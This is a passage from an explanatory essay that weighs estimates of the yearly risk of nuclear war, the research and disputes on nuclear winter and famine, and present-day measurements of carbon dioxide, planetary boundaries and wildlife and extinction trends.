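The median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent. The chance that a president would launch was the hardest number to estimate, because it has never happened. The model began by treating every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so even three serious alarms without a launch would leave an average estimate of 20 per cent for the next one. Barrett and colleagues accept that such assumptions probably make some of their inputs too high, but they also left out other ways a war could start by mistake.

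| Event | Probability per year | Probability over 44 years |
|---|---|---|
| War in 1962, by Kennedy's odds | 0.9–1.6% | 33–50% |
| War in 1962, by Bundy's odds | up to 0.02% | up to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war after a Cuba-type crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 1–20% |
| Launch after a false alarm | 0.02–7% | 1–96% |

These figures shouldn't be averaged, because they describe different events. The last row also applies alarm rates from seven years to the entire Cold War. CRASSH, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, reviewed four estimates of this kind and settled on about 0.1 per cent a year, but said the risk could be considerably higher. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of war over 44 years would be about 4 per cent.

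Scouras doubts that any of these numbers deserve much confidence, because they differ enormously and depend on either intuition or "simple, perhaps simplistic, analysis". He notes that personal estimates tend to be 1 per cent or 50 per cent, which suggests that people can't distinguish finely between levels of risk. The odds in 1962 may also be a poor guide to a future crisis with different leaders and weapons.

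These objections apply just as much to claims that the risk was tiny. The estimates still show which assumptions matter. Anyone who thinks the Cold War was safe has to explain why a crisis like the one in 1962 would very rarely lead to nuclear use, or why first use would very rarely escalate.

### What decades without nuclear war prove

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is strong evidence against a risk of nuclear war as high as 10 per cent a year, but it hardly helps to choose between 1 and 0.1 per cent. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back for fear of retaliation, from 1955, or 71 years ago. The probability of getting through 71 years without a nuclear war would be about 1 in 1,800 at a yearly risk of 10 per cent, 49 per cent at 1 per cent and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1 per cent means a 63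 per cent chance of nuclear war, and 0.1 per cent means a 10 per cent chance.

Hellman tries to narrow the range by looking at crises. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a major nuclear war would happen after about 1,000 years on average. If a crisis like 1962 happens every 60 years or so, there would be more than a dozen in that time. He thinks each would carry a risk of more than 10 per cent, so surviving them all would take remarkable luck. He therefore prefers an estimate of about 1 per cent a year. The argument is reasonable if he is right about the risk in 1962. But if Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 is right, 17 such crises would carry a combined risk of only about 16 per cent.

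In Hellman's view, nuclear near misses warn of a danger that a clean record can hide, as tyre failures did on the supersonic airliner Concorde. Before July 2000 Concorde had never had a fatal crash, but its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than one in ten of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. That month a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Nuclear near misses are harder to count than burst tyres, however, because historians disagree about what qualifies as one.

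The historical record also has a selection effect. If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it, so anyone who studies the Cold War would find that it ended peacefully, however dangerous it had been. Baum and colleagues mention this as a reason to think the true risk is higher than the record suggests.

The size of the effect depends on how many people a war would kill. Suppose the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War was either 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and both seem equally likely at first. Learning that no war happened would normally reduce the probability that the higher risk was the true one from 50 per cent to 34 per cent. If a war would have left no survivors, some philosophers argue that this probability should stay at 50 per cent, because anyone alive to observe the outcome would find peace whichever risk was true. If three people in eight would have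 survived, the same reasoning gives about 43 per cent.

Other philosophers reject this correction. They argue that a person is also more likely to exist if the Cold War was safe, and including this brings the answer back to 34 per cent. The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, since most studies predict many survivors. It also matters less for near misses, because they kill few people and leave witnesses.

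The risk also varied greatly during those decades. Hellman estimates that the worst month of 1962 probably carried more than 10 per cent of all the risk since 1955, though it made up only about 0.13 per cent of that time. Because risk can be so concentrated, a decade without a crisis is poor evidence that the next crisis will end safely.

### Arsenals and crises today

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, nearly 90 per cent of them American or Russian. Having fewer warheads limits how much a war could destroy, but their number is a poor guide to how likely a war is. In 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had about 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300, together well under half the later peak. Scouras warns that deep cuts could make war more likely if they made its consequences seem less frightening.

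New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty was already weak, since inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Both countries could deploy more warheads by loading ones they already have in storage onto existing missiles. China, which was never part of the treaty, had about 600 warheads in 2025 and is expanding its arsenal quickly.

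Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, compared with four in 1962, and dangerous incidents have continued since the Cold War. In 1999 an American general ordered a British one to confront Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo. The British general refused, saying, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you". In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

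The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) describes several recent confrontations. Russia has made thinly veiled nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine, and its drones have entered NATO countries. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for 88 hours, using drones and missiles against each other for the first time. In June Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons but had enough uranium to make several with further enrichment. The Bulletin also found that nuclear rivals had almost stopped talking about how to avoid a nuclear war.

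In 2022 Hellman compared each year of the war in Ukraine to one turn at Russian roulette, or a 1 in 6 chance of a major nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of avoiding a major nuclear war during the first four years would have been about 48 per cent. At 1 in 60 a year, it would have been about 94 per cent. The absence of a major nuclear war in those years is therefore only weak evidence against his estimate, but he also offers little evidence for choosing 1 in 6 over 1 in 60.

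None of the confrontations of 2025 closely resembles October 1962, when American and Soviet forces faced each other directly and Kennedy was considering an invasion of Cuba that could have drawn a nuclear response. The worst days of that crisis were probably more dangerous than any day in 2025. It is much harder to say whether an ordinary year now is safer than an ordinary year of the Cold War. Arsenals are smaller, but more countries have nuclear weapons, and Washington and Moscow have lost the inspections and treaty limits they built up after 1962.

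## Simulations of nuclear winter and famine

A large nuclear war could ruin harvests across most of the world within a year or two, much faster than any other ecological damage people can cause. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight even over countries that stayed out of the war. The best-known estimate is that more than 5 billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The actual toll would depend on how survivors responded to the food shortage and on how much smoke rose high enough to stay in the air, which researchers dispute.

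### From explosions to famine

The pulse of heat from a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave that follows puts out some of these but also wrecks buildings and starts new fires. If enough fuel burns close together, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with a strong column of rising air. Otherwise the fire spreads with the wind, as many wildfires do, and its smoke tends to stay lower.

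Soot is the most important part of the smoke because it absorbs sunlight. Rain and settling remove most soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks. Soot lasts longer in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up, because there is almost no rain and little vertical mixing there. Sunlight also heats the soot and the surrounding air, which carries the soot higher.

Robock, Oman and Stenchikov found in *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (2007) that soot from a large war would take 4.6 years to fall to about 37 per cent of its original amount. Particles from a typical volcanic eruption take one year to fall that far. After three years, about 52 per cent of the soot (e^(−3/4.6)) and 5 per cent of the volcanic particles (e^(−3)) would remain.

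With less sunlight, the land cools within weeks. Less water evaporates, so less rain falls, and the summer monsoons weaken because the land no longer gets much warmer than the sea. Crops then lack light, warmth and water, and many don't ripen before the growing season ends. Famine begins once people have eaten the stored food.

Scientists know much more about the climate system than about the fires at the start of this sequence or the ecosystems and human behaviour at the end. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies study ordered by the US Congress, calls knowledge of the climate system "relatively robust".

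Wildfires provide some evidence about how smoke rises. In Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, sunlight heated wildfire smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But these fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the main famine study, and forests burn differently from cities.

### The studies of the 1980s

Paul Crutzen and John Birks first suggested in 1982 that smoke from a nuclear war could change the global climate. A year later, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan and two colleagues simulated the effect and named it "nuclear winter". Their main scenario had 225 million tonnes of smoke. In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov simulated a war that used a third of the world's arsenal and produced about 150 million tonnes of smoke, and they also found temperatures far below freezing.

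The models were crude. Turco's team simulated a single column of air over the middle of a continent, with no ocean to slow the cooling. Several models that included winds could simulate only 20 to 40 days. Later studies found less extreme cold, and in 1986 two researchers used the phrase "nuclear autumn". Some people in government concluded that the theory was wrong, although the two researchers still expected large effects.

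In 2007, Robock and colleagues simulated nuclear winter again, using a model that included the ocean, reached 80 kilometres up and ran for ten years. With 150 million tonnes of smoke, the average global temperature fell by 7 to 8 °C and stayed that low for years. In the last ice age, the world was about 5 °C colder than today. Night temperatures in Iowa stayed below freezing for more than a year. However, the researchers took their amounts of smoke from earlier studies, so the better climate model did not help settle how much smoke a war would produce.

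### How many people would starve

Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues published the fullest estimate of the famine in *Nature Food* in 2022. They simulated five wars between India and Pakistan and one between Russia and the United States and its allies. Depending on the war, 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot entered the stratosphere during one week in May.

A climate model calculated the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight over the following years. Xia and colleagues used these changes in one model of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat and another of ocean fisheries. They assumed that all other crops would decline by the same percentage as these four, and that meat and milk would decline with the supply of pasture and feed.

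The smallest simulated war cooled the world's farmland by up to 1.5 °C and reduced calories from the four crops by 7 per cent over the first five years, a larger drop than any since global records began in 1961. The largest cooled farmland by up to 14.8 °C and destroyed about 90 per cent of crop calories in the third and fourth years. Fish catches fell less, but fish provide too few calories to make up for the lost grain.

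| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 31% |
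| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| US and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

In every war but the smallest, the famine would pass the 10 per cent threshold for a global catastrophe. The shares are based on the study's 2010 population of 6.7 billion. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's figure of roughly 3 billion survivors seems to come from subtracting 5 billion deaths from today's population, but by the study's numbers, only about 1.4 billion people would still have food.

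These are calculations of how many people the food could support, and they depend on assumptions about what people would do. Xia and colleagues assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year and that international food trade would stop completely. They also assumed that each country would give people half of its animal feed grain, then provide 1,911 calories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to the rest. Distributing food this way keeps the estimated deaths low, because sharing too little food equally could starve everyone.

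The assumption that trade stops has a large effect on the results for the smaller wars. Even with normal harvests, an end to trade would leave about 5 per cent of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food grown in their own countries. The figure in the table's first row is lower, at 255 million, because in that scenario people eat some of the animals' grain. Closed borders could therefore account for much of the hunger after the smallest war.

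If countries instead shared food equally, ate all the grain they now feed to animals and wasted no food at home, everyone could survive even the war with 47 million tonnes of soot, for which the table shows 2.5 billion people without food. Such measures would help much less in the largest war. With trade stopped, ending all household waste lowered the number without food only from 5.3 to 5.1 billion.

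Xia and colleagues also left out foods that need little sunlight and changes in farming, such as planting hardier crops or moving fields to warmer regions. Rivers and colleagues concluded in 2024 that rapid adaptation, combined with continued trade and food aid, could prevent many and perhaps all of the famine deaths. This may be physically possible, but it would require extraordinary cooperation just after a nuclear war. Several governments restricted rice exports in 2007–08 in response to a far smaller disturbance.

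Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. It leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, killing frosts, radioactive contamination and the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground as soot damaged the ozone layer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited war could cause water, power and financial systems to fail far from the explosions. The figure of 5 billion is best read as what could happen if the soot estimate is right and governments respond badly, not as an upper limit.

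### The dispute over soot

All of these simulations start with soot already high in the atmosphere. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons, doubt that soot would rise that high. They re-examined the smallest war in the table, which *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* had simulated in 2007.

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, first simulated 5 million tonnes of soot placed at an altitude of about 9 to 13 kilometres and found roughly the same climate effects as earlier researchers. They then simulated the fires themselves, which produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it. The resulting cooling was much weaker and was statistically detectable only in the first five years. None of their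 simulations produced a nuclear winter.

Alan Robock, Brian Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that the simulated fire had too little fuel and too much wind, and that the simulation was too short. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds, which can push smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists tested a range of fuel loads and defended the wind speed and the length of the simulation. They accepted that condensation needed more research and that their fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that a firestorm was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

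Both sides' arguments about condensation have merit, because the clouds that lift smoke can also rain it out. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) reports that the two groups used the same climate model but disagreed about the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Better climate models therefore can't settle the dispute.

A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, tested the same war with different amounts of fuel. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) simulated individual fire plumes and fed the results into a global model. ZME Science reports that simulated fires in dense cities cooled the world by 1 to 1.5 °C, while those in suburbs had little or no effect. The central question is therefore how much burnable material cities contain, and nobody has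 good data on this for most of them.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that scientists' conclusions about nuclear winter partly reflect who employs them. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while the weapons laboratories have played it down since the 1980s. If nuclear winter is real, even a successful first strike could starve the country that launched it, which would undermine a strategy that Ross believes benefits the laboratories. He also criticises the laboratories for not working with their civilian colleagues.

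The pattern is a good reason to examine the laboratories' assumptions, but it can't show how high smoke would rise. Ross acknowledges that the early nuclear winter researchers had political aims too. The Livermore results also fit his account poorly, because they include substantial cooling. Other researchers can't easily obtain the Los Alamos data and code to repeat the work, which is a more practical problem.

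The other side also has a replication problem, because a small group of researchers has done much of the climate modelling and many later papers reuse their results. For example, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates skin cancer deaths from existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. Such papers add to what is known about the consequences, but they don't independently test how much soot a war would produce.

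The case for scepticism is strongest for the small war that Los Alamos simulated, and weaker for a war in which thousands of larger weapons hit many kinds of city, some of which would probably burn well.

### The National Academies study

A National Academies committee reviewed this research in June 2025 and proposed four scenarios for future studies: wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and a single explosion. The scenarios assume that countries would use about half their weapons and keep the rest in reserve. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate cooling or deaths for any scenario. Its task excluded radioactive fallout.

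The largest of these wars has fewer than half the 4,400 weapons behind the estimate of 5 billion deaths. Soot doesn't necessarily fall in proportion, because the first weapons may hit the most flammable targets. In the table, 500 weapons produce 47 million tonnes of soot, but nearly nine times as many weapons produce only about three times as much. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies. An attack on remote missile silos would also burn far less than an attack on cities, and the National Academies want future scenarios to include both.

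The committee warns that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the famine. The amount of soot in the stratosphere depends on the amount of fuel, the share that burns, the soot produced per tonne burned and the share of soot that rises high enough. If each of these four numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 16. The errors would usually partly cancel, but they might not if all four came from the same mistaken picture of how cities burn. Crops, trade and government decisions add further uncertainty.

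Some later effects may vary less than the amount of soot does. Once smoke blocks most sunlight, adding more makes little difference to the light at the ground. The committee calls this saturation. Because of it, a large error in estimating the soot from a very large war might cause only a modest error in estimating the cooling.

The committee's main finding is that researchers have done too little modelling, coordinated it poorly and not tested their models enough. It recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announced a lecture by Toon in October, no federal agency has developed a research programme, and nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) notes that a United Nations scientific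 panel was still updating the evidence in November. The panel's report is due in 2027.

### The Tambora eruption as a check

Nobody can test nuclear winter directly, but large volcanic eruptions also block sunlight. Tambora, on the Indonesian island of Sumbawa, erupted in April 1815 and cooled the Northern Hemisphere by roughly half a degree in 1816. Frosts that summer killed crops in New England, where farmers sold livestock they could no longer feed and people ate fish they had previously considered unpalatable. In western and central Europe, a cold, wet summer ruined harvests, grain prices more than doubled in some places, and famine followed.

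This is good evidence that modest cooling can cause serious harvest losses. Some regions cooled much more than the average, and a single frost at the wrong time can destroy a crop. People in New England also gave up animals when feed ran short, which makes the study's assumption about livestock more plausible. But Europe had just come out of the Napoleonic Wars, so the weather alone doesn't explain the hunger there.

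Tambora is a much poorer guide to a large nuclear war. Its particles were mostly sulphate, which reflects sunlight, warms very little and falls out of the stratosphere fairly quickly, so harvests soon recovered. Soot absorbs sunlight, which warms it and makes it rise, so it stays for years. The largest simulated war also cools farmland by tens of times the average cooling after Tambora. No eruption in recorded history shows how modern crops would respond to such severe cooling.

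Railways, ships and modern forecasting would make a single bad harvest like that of 1816 much easier to survive today. But a nuclear war could destroy the ports and fuel supplies that make relief possible, and it would cause several bad harvests in a row.

The climate model that Robock and colleagues used reproduced the cooling after two other eruptions, Laki in 1783 and Katmai in 1912. This supports the link between lost sunlight and lower temperatures, but it doesn't show how much soot burning cities would send up.

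### Would a war in the 1980s have been worse?

In 1986 the world had nearly six times as many warheads as it has now, so an all-out war then would probably have been ecologically worse than one today, but not six times worse. When Robock and colleagues tripled the smoke from 50 to 150 million tonnes, the cooling only about doubled. And once a war has destroyed 90 per cent of crop production, more smoke can destroy only the remaining 10 per cent. It might still have done further damage in places such as Australia, where the simulated wheat harvest held up fairly well even after the largest war.

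The bigger difference is that the risk of catastrophe in the 1980s depended less on the disputed soot estimates. A 1990 study estimated that a major war would produce 20 to 290 million tonnes of smoke. If only a tenth as much soot reached the stratosphere as the more pessimistic researchers assume, a war they expect to send up 150 million tonnes would send up 15 million, which would leave about 900 million people without food by the estimates in the table. The same correction would reduce 290 million tonnes to 29 million, still enough to put more than 1.4 billion people at risk.

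Other changes since then make a war today more dangerous. Cities have grown, so the same number of weapons could burn more fuel, and more countries rely on imported food. The population has also risen from about 5 billion in 1986 to 8.3 billion. A war that starved four people in five would have killed about 4 billion then and would kill 6.6 billion now. An all-out war in the 1980s might therefore have killed a larger share of humanity but fewer people.

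During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev knew that a war could destroy their countries. Nobody proposed the idea of nuclear winter until 20 years later, so they could not have known that a war might also starve people on the other side of the world.

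## Measurements of the Earth system today

Scientists have only simulated nuclear winter, but they can measure the damage people are doing to the Earth now. The air contains more carbon dioxide than at any time since humans evolved, and the amount is rising about ten times faster than at any known point in the past 50,000 years. Other changes, including the warming so far, have closer precedents. If "close to collapse" refers to how far people have pushed the planet from its earlier state, good evidence supports the claim that today is unprecedented. Nobody has measured how much further people could push it before food or water supplies failed globally.

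### Carbon dioxide and temperature in the long record

As Antarctic snow turns to ice under its own weight, it traps bubbles of air. Researchers drill out cores of this ice, date the layers and measure the carbon dioxide in the bubbles. In one continuous record going back 800,000 years, carbon dioxide ranged from about 170 parts per million (ppm) in the coldest periods to about 300 ppm in the warmest. It was 280 ppm before the industrial revolution, passed 350 ppm in 1987 and has reached 426 ppm, as Thompson (2026) reports in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them*.

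Scattered pieces of ice up to two million years old also contain air with less than 300 ppm of carbon dioxide. For earlier periods, scientists rely on indirect evidence, such as the chemistry of fossil plankton shells. IEMA's *Six out of nine planetary boundaries breached scientists warn* gives today's level as the highest in 15 million years, while other reconstructions suggest 3 to 5 million. By any of these estimates, the level was last this high before our species existed.

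The speed of the rise is just as unusual. At the end of the last ice age, carbon dioxide increased by roughly 80 ppm over 7,000 years, or about 1 ppm a century. It now increases by about 2.5 ppm a year. In 2024, Kathleen Wendt and colleagues searched a detailed ice core covering the past 50,000 years for faster natural jumps. The fastest they found was 14 ppm in 55 years, a tenth of today's rate. Older ice is less detailed because air can move through the snow for decades or centuries before the bubbles close, which would blur a short spike. A rise as large as today's should still be visible, since much of the extra carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

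Burning fossil fuels releases about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. Geologists have found one past release that might compare, during a sudden warming 56 million years ago. Richard Zeebe and colleagues estimated in 2016 that it amounted to at most about 1.1 billion tonnes a year over some 4,000 years.

The temperature record is less clear-cut. Thermometers give a reliable global average only from about 1850. For earlier periods, scientists use evidence such as the magnesium in plankton shells on the sea floor, which varies with the temperature of the water the plankton lived in. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that 2011–2020 was probably warmer than any period of several centuries in the Holocene, the mild period that began about 11,700 years ago, after the last ice age. The warmest part of the Holocene, around 6,500 years ago, was 0.2 to 1 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century, while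 the last decade has averaged about 1.2 °C warmer.

Around 125,000 years ago, the world was 0.5 to 1.5 °C warmer than in the late nineteenth century. Ripple and colleagues think 2024 was probably hotter than the peak of that period, but a single year isn't directly comparable with sediment records, which average over centuries, so some individual years back then may have been hotter than 2024. *Homo sapiens* lived through that period, but had no coastal cities at risk when the sea eventually rose 5 to 10 metres above its present level.

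| Measure | Today | Closest earlier value | How far back today is a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 426 ppm | About 300 ppm | The whole existence of *Homo sapiens*, and probably at least 3 million years |
| Rise in carbon dioxide | 2.5 ppm a year | 0.25 ppm a year | At least 50,000 years |
| Temperature above 1850–1900 | About 1.2 °C over a decade | Up to 1 °C in the Holocene, up to 1.5 °C 125,000 years ago | Recorded history and probably the Holocene |
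| Speed of warming | About 0.25 °C a decade | About 0.05 °C a century at the end of the ice age | At least 2,000 years |

The last row compares global averages. Greenland warmed by 8 °C or more within decades several times during the last ice age, and people elsewhere survived any effects on their own weather. But they were few and mobile, and none of them farmed, since all farming societies have developed in the Holocene.

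### How scientists set planetary boundaries

Carbon dioxide is only one of the things people are changing. In 2009 the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström and colleagues identified nine processes that keep the Earth system stable, and proposed a planetary boundary for each. Researchers choose one or two measurable indicators, called "control variables", for each process and use Holocene conditions as a baseline. They estimate the range over which the risk of serious change begins to climb, and usually set the boundary at the cautious end.

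For carbon dioxide the range is 350 to 450 ppm, so the boundary is 350 ppm. Concentrations within the range are in the "zone of increasing risk", and those above 450 ppm are in the "high-risk zone", which *Planetary Health Check 2025* describes as having "a strong possibility of severe, irreversible damage". The report is from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany, where Rockström is now director. Measurements alone can't determine where to set the boundary, because that is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

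The latest assessment, Caesar and Rockström's *Planetary Health Check 2026*, found that people have crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) lists four in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity (the variety and productivity of living things), flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and "novel entities" such as plastics and synthetic chemicals. Forest loss, freshwater change and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and aerosols (the fine particles that form haze) remain within their global limits, though haze over South Asia exceeds a proposed regional limit.

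The values below come from Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), a companion to the assessment by a group that illustrates it.

| Indicator | 2026 reading | Boundary | High-risk line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 426 ppm | 350 ppm | 450 ppm |
| Extra heat trapped by human activity | 3.1 watts per square metre | 1 | 1.5 |
| Forest remaining | 64% of original cover | 78% | 54% |
| Share of plant growth taken by people | 21% | 10% | 20% |
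| Extinctions per million species a year | About 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Ozone layer | 285.7 Dobson Units | 277 | 263 |

According to Muser Press' *2026 report finds seven planetary boundaries beyond safe limits* (2026), all seven breached boundaries are further past their limits than ever recorded. Yet some published readings improved between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The share of original forest remaining rose from 59 to 64 per cent, and the share of plant growth taken by people fell from 30 to 21 per cent. Forests did not regrow that much in a year. Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries* warns that each edition uses its own definitions, so a reading can change "because the science moved rather than because the planet did".

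As seawater absorbs carbon dioxide, it loses carbonate, which corals and shellfish need to build skeletons and shells. Scientists track this process, ocean acidification, using the aragonite saturation state, and the boundary is 80 per cent of its pre-industrial value. The boundary was 2.75 for years, but the 2025 assessment revised its estimate of the pre-industrial value upwards, which raised the boundary to 2.86. The measured value of 2.84 was just below the new boundary, but would have been within the safe zone under the old one. Ocean acidification is getting worse, but the reported seventh breach was due in large part to the improved pre-industrial estimate.

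### The dispute over global limits

Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, an American research group, argued in 2012 that six of the nine processes have no known global threshold. They accepted that climate change, ocean acidification and ozone loss work on a planetary scale. A tonne of carbon dioxide, for instance, has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. But fertiliser pollutes particular rivers and pumping water dries out particular valleys, so a global limit for these merely adds up local problems.

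Suppose there are ten lakes, and each can absorb 10 tonnes of fertiliser a year before algae choke it, so the global limit is 100 tonnes. If farmers use only 60 tonnes but all of it runs into three lakes, those three die even though the total is well below the limit. A global total can also hide places that need more fertiliser. Many African farmers use too little, and using more would raise their harvests even though it would push the global total further past the boundary.

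In 2018 the ecologists José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm made a related objection about biodiversity. They saw no evidence that ecosystems worldwide would fail at a particular rate of extinction, and they feared that a limit would encourage governments to treat losses below it as harmless. William Schlesinger, an expert on nutrient cycles, had raised the same worry about pollution when the boundaries first appeared.

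Rockström and colleagues replied that a boundary was never meant to be a tipping point. They had already said in their 2009 paper that some of the processes have no known global threshold. They place boundaries where risk begins to rise, well before any threshold that may exist, and they don't regard damage below the limit as acceptable. They have also added regional detail, such as the 2025 assessment's map of freshwater change by river basin.

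The reply is fair, since a speed limit of 30 miles an hour can be sensible even though nothing special happens at 31. But if most boundaries don't mark thresholds, "seven of nine breached" means that people have gone past what one group of experts considers prudent in seven respects, some global and some mainly local. It can't mean that seven of nine Earth systems have failed or are about to, so the count is limited evidence of how close collapse is.

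### Ozone: a boundary that people stepped back from

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm living things. In the twentieth century, manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators and spray cans. These gases drifted up and destroyed ozone, especially in the Antarctic spring, when levels over parts of the continent fell from about 300 Dobson Units, the standard measure of ozone thickness, to around 100. The boundary for ozone is 277 Dobson Units, 5 per cent below the earlier global average, and levels over Antarctica were far below it by the 1990s.

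In 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which phased out CFCs. The global average for ozone is now 285.7 units. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery takes this long because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The latest assessment also reports that the recovery has slowed, as Sangomla notes.

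Ozone is the best evidence that a breach need not be permanent, but it was an easier problem than most of the others because a small number of companies made CFCs and they could develop substitutes. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy. Ending emissions would stop carbon dioxide from accumulating, but the concentration would take a very long time to fall back to 350 ppm, and extinctions are permanent.

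### Extinction rates and wildlife declines

Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species-years. One species observed for a million years, or a million species observed for one year, makes a million species-years. The rate in the distant past was probably between 0.1 and 2. The planetary boundary is 10, and the Planetary Health Check estimates the present rate at about 100.

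Birds allow a rough check because people have watched them more carefully than any other large group. There are about 11,000 species, and some 160 are known to have died out since 1500. Over 5.8 million species-years, that is about 28 extinctions per million. The true rate must be higher, since some birds vanished before anyone described them. The documented rate is well below 100 per million species-years but more than ten times the natural rate. Most species of insects and other small animals have no scientific name, so any extinction rate for them is largely an extrapolation.

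Many more species are in danger than have died out. Globaïa's *How likely is the harm, if we do nothing?* cites a 2019 assessment by IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, which estimated that around one million species are threatened with extinction.

The most quoted figure on wildlife comes from WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026), which gives an average decline of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2022 in the size of monitored populations of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that this does not measure how many animals or species have disappeared, though newspapers often report it as a loss of 73 per cent of the world's animals. The figure also leaves out plants and all invertebrates.

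The index averages percentage changes using a geometric mean. If a herd of 10,000 antelope grows to 11,000 and a colony of 100 frogs shrinks to one, the antelope are at 1.1 times their old number and the frogs at 0.01 times. The geometric mean is the square root of 1.1 × 0.01, or about 0.10, so the index would show an average decline of 90 per cent even though the total number of animals rose by 9 per cent.

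The Living Planet Index covers almost 36,000 animal populations, weighted by region and type of animal. Our World in Data (2026) reports that about half of them declined and the rest were stable or growing. In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues found that extreme losses in fewer than 3 per cent of populations accounted for the whole average decline in an earlier version of the index. Without those populations, the trend was slightly upward. These losses still matter, since a frog colony reduced to one animal is close to gone. But the result suggests that severe losses are concentrated in particular places and groups, which a single global percentage doesn't show.

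The monitored populations are not a random sample, so the index could overstate the decline since 1970. Because it starts in 1970, it could also miss much of the earlier damage. People had already killed most of the great whales and cleared most of Europe's forests by then.

### Is this a sixth mass extinction?

Geologists usually define a mass extinction as the loss of at least three-quarters of all species in a geologically short time, which can be as long as two million years. There have been five in the past 540 million years. The last was 66 million years ago, when an asteroid struck and most of the dinosaurs died out.

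John Wiens and Kristen Saban argued in *Questioning the sixth mass extinction* (2025) that present losses are far below the 75 per cent of species that marks a mass extinction. Only about 0.1 per cent of known species have gone extinct in the past 500 years, many of them on islands, where introduced rats and cats did much of the killing. Most projections of future losses also fall well short of 75 per cent. In a separate study the same year, they found that extinctions in several groups had peaked about a century ago. They still regard the loss of species as a serious crisis.

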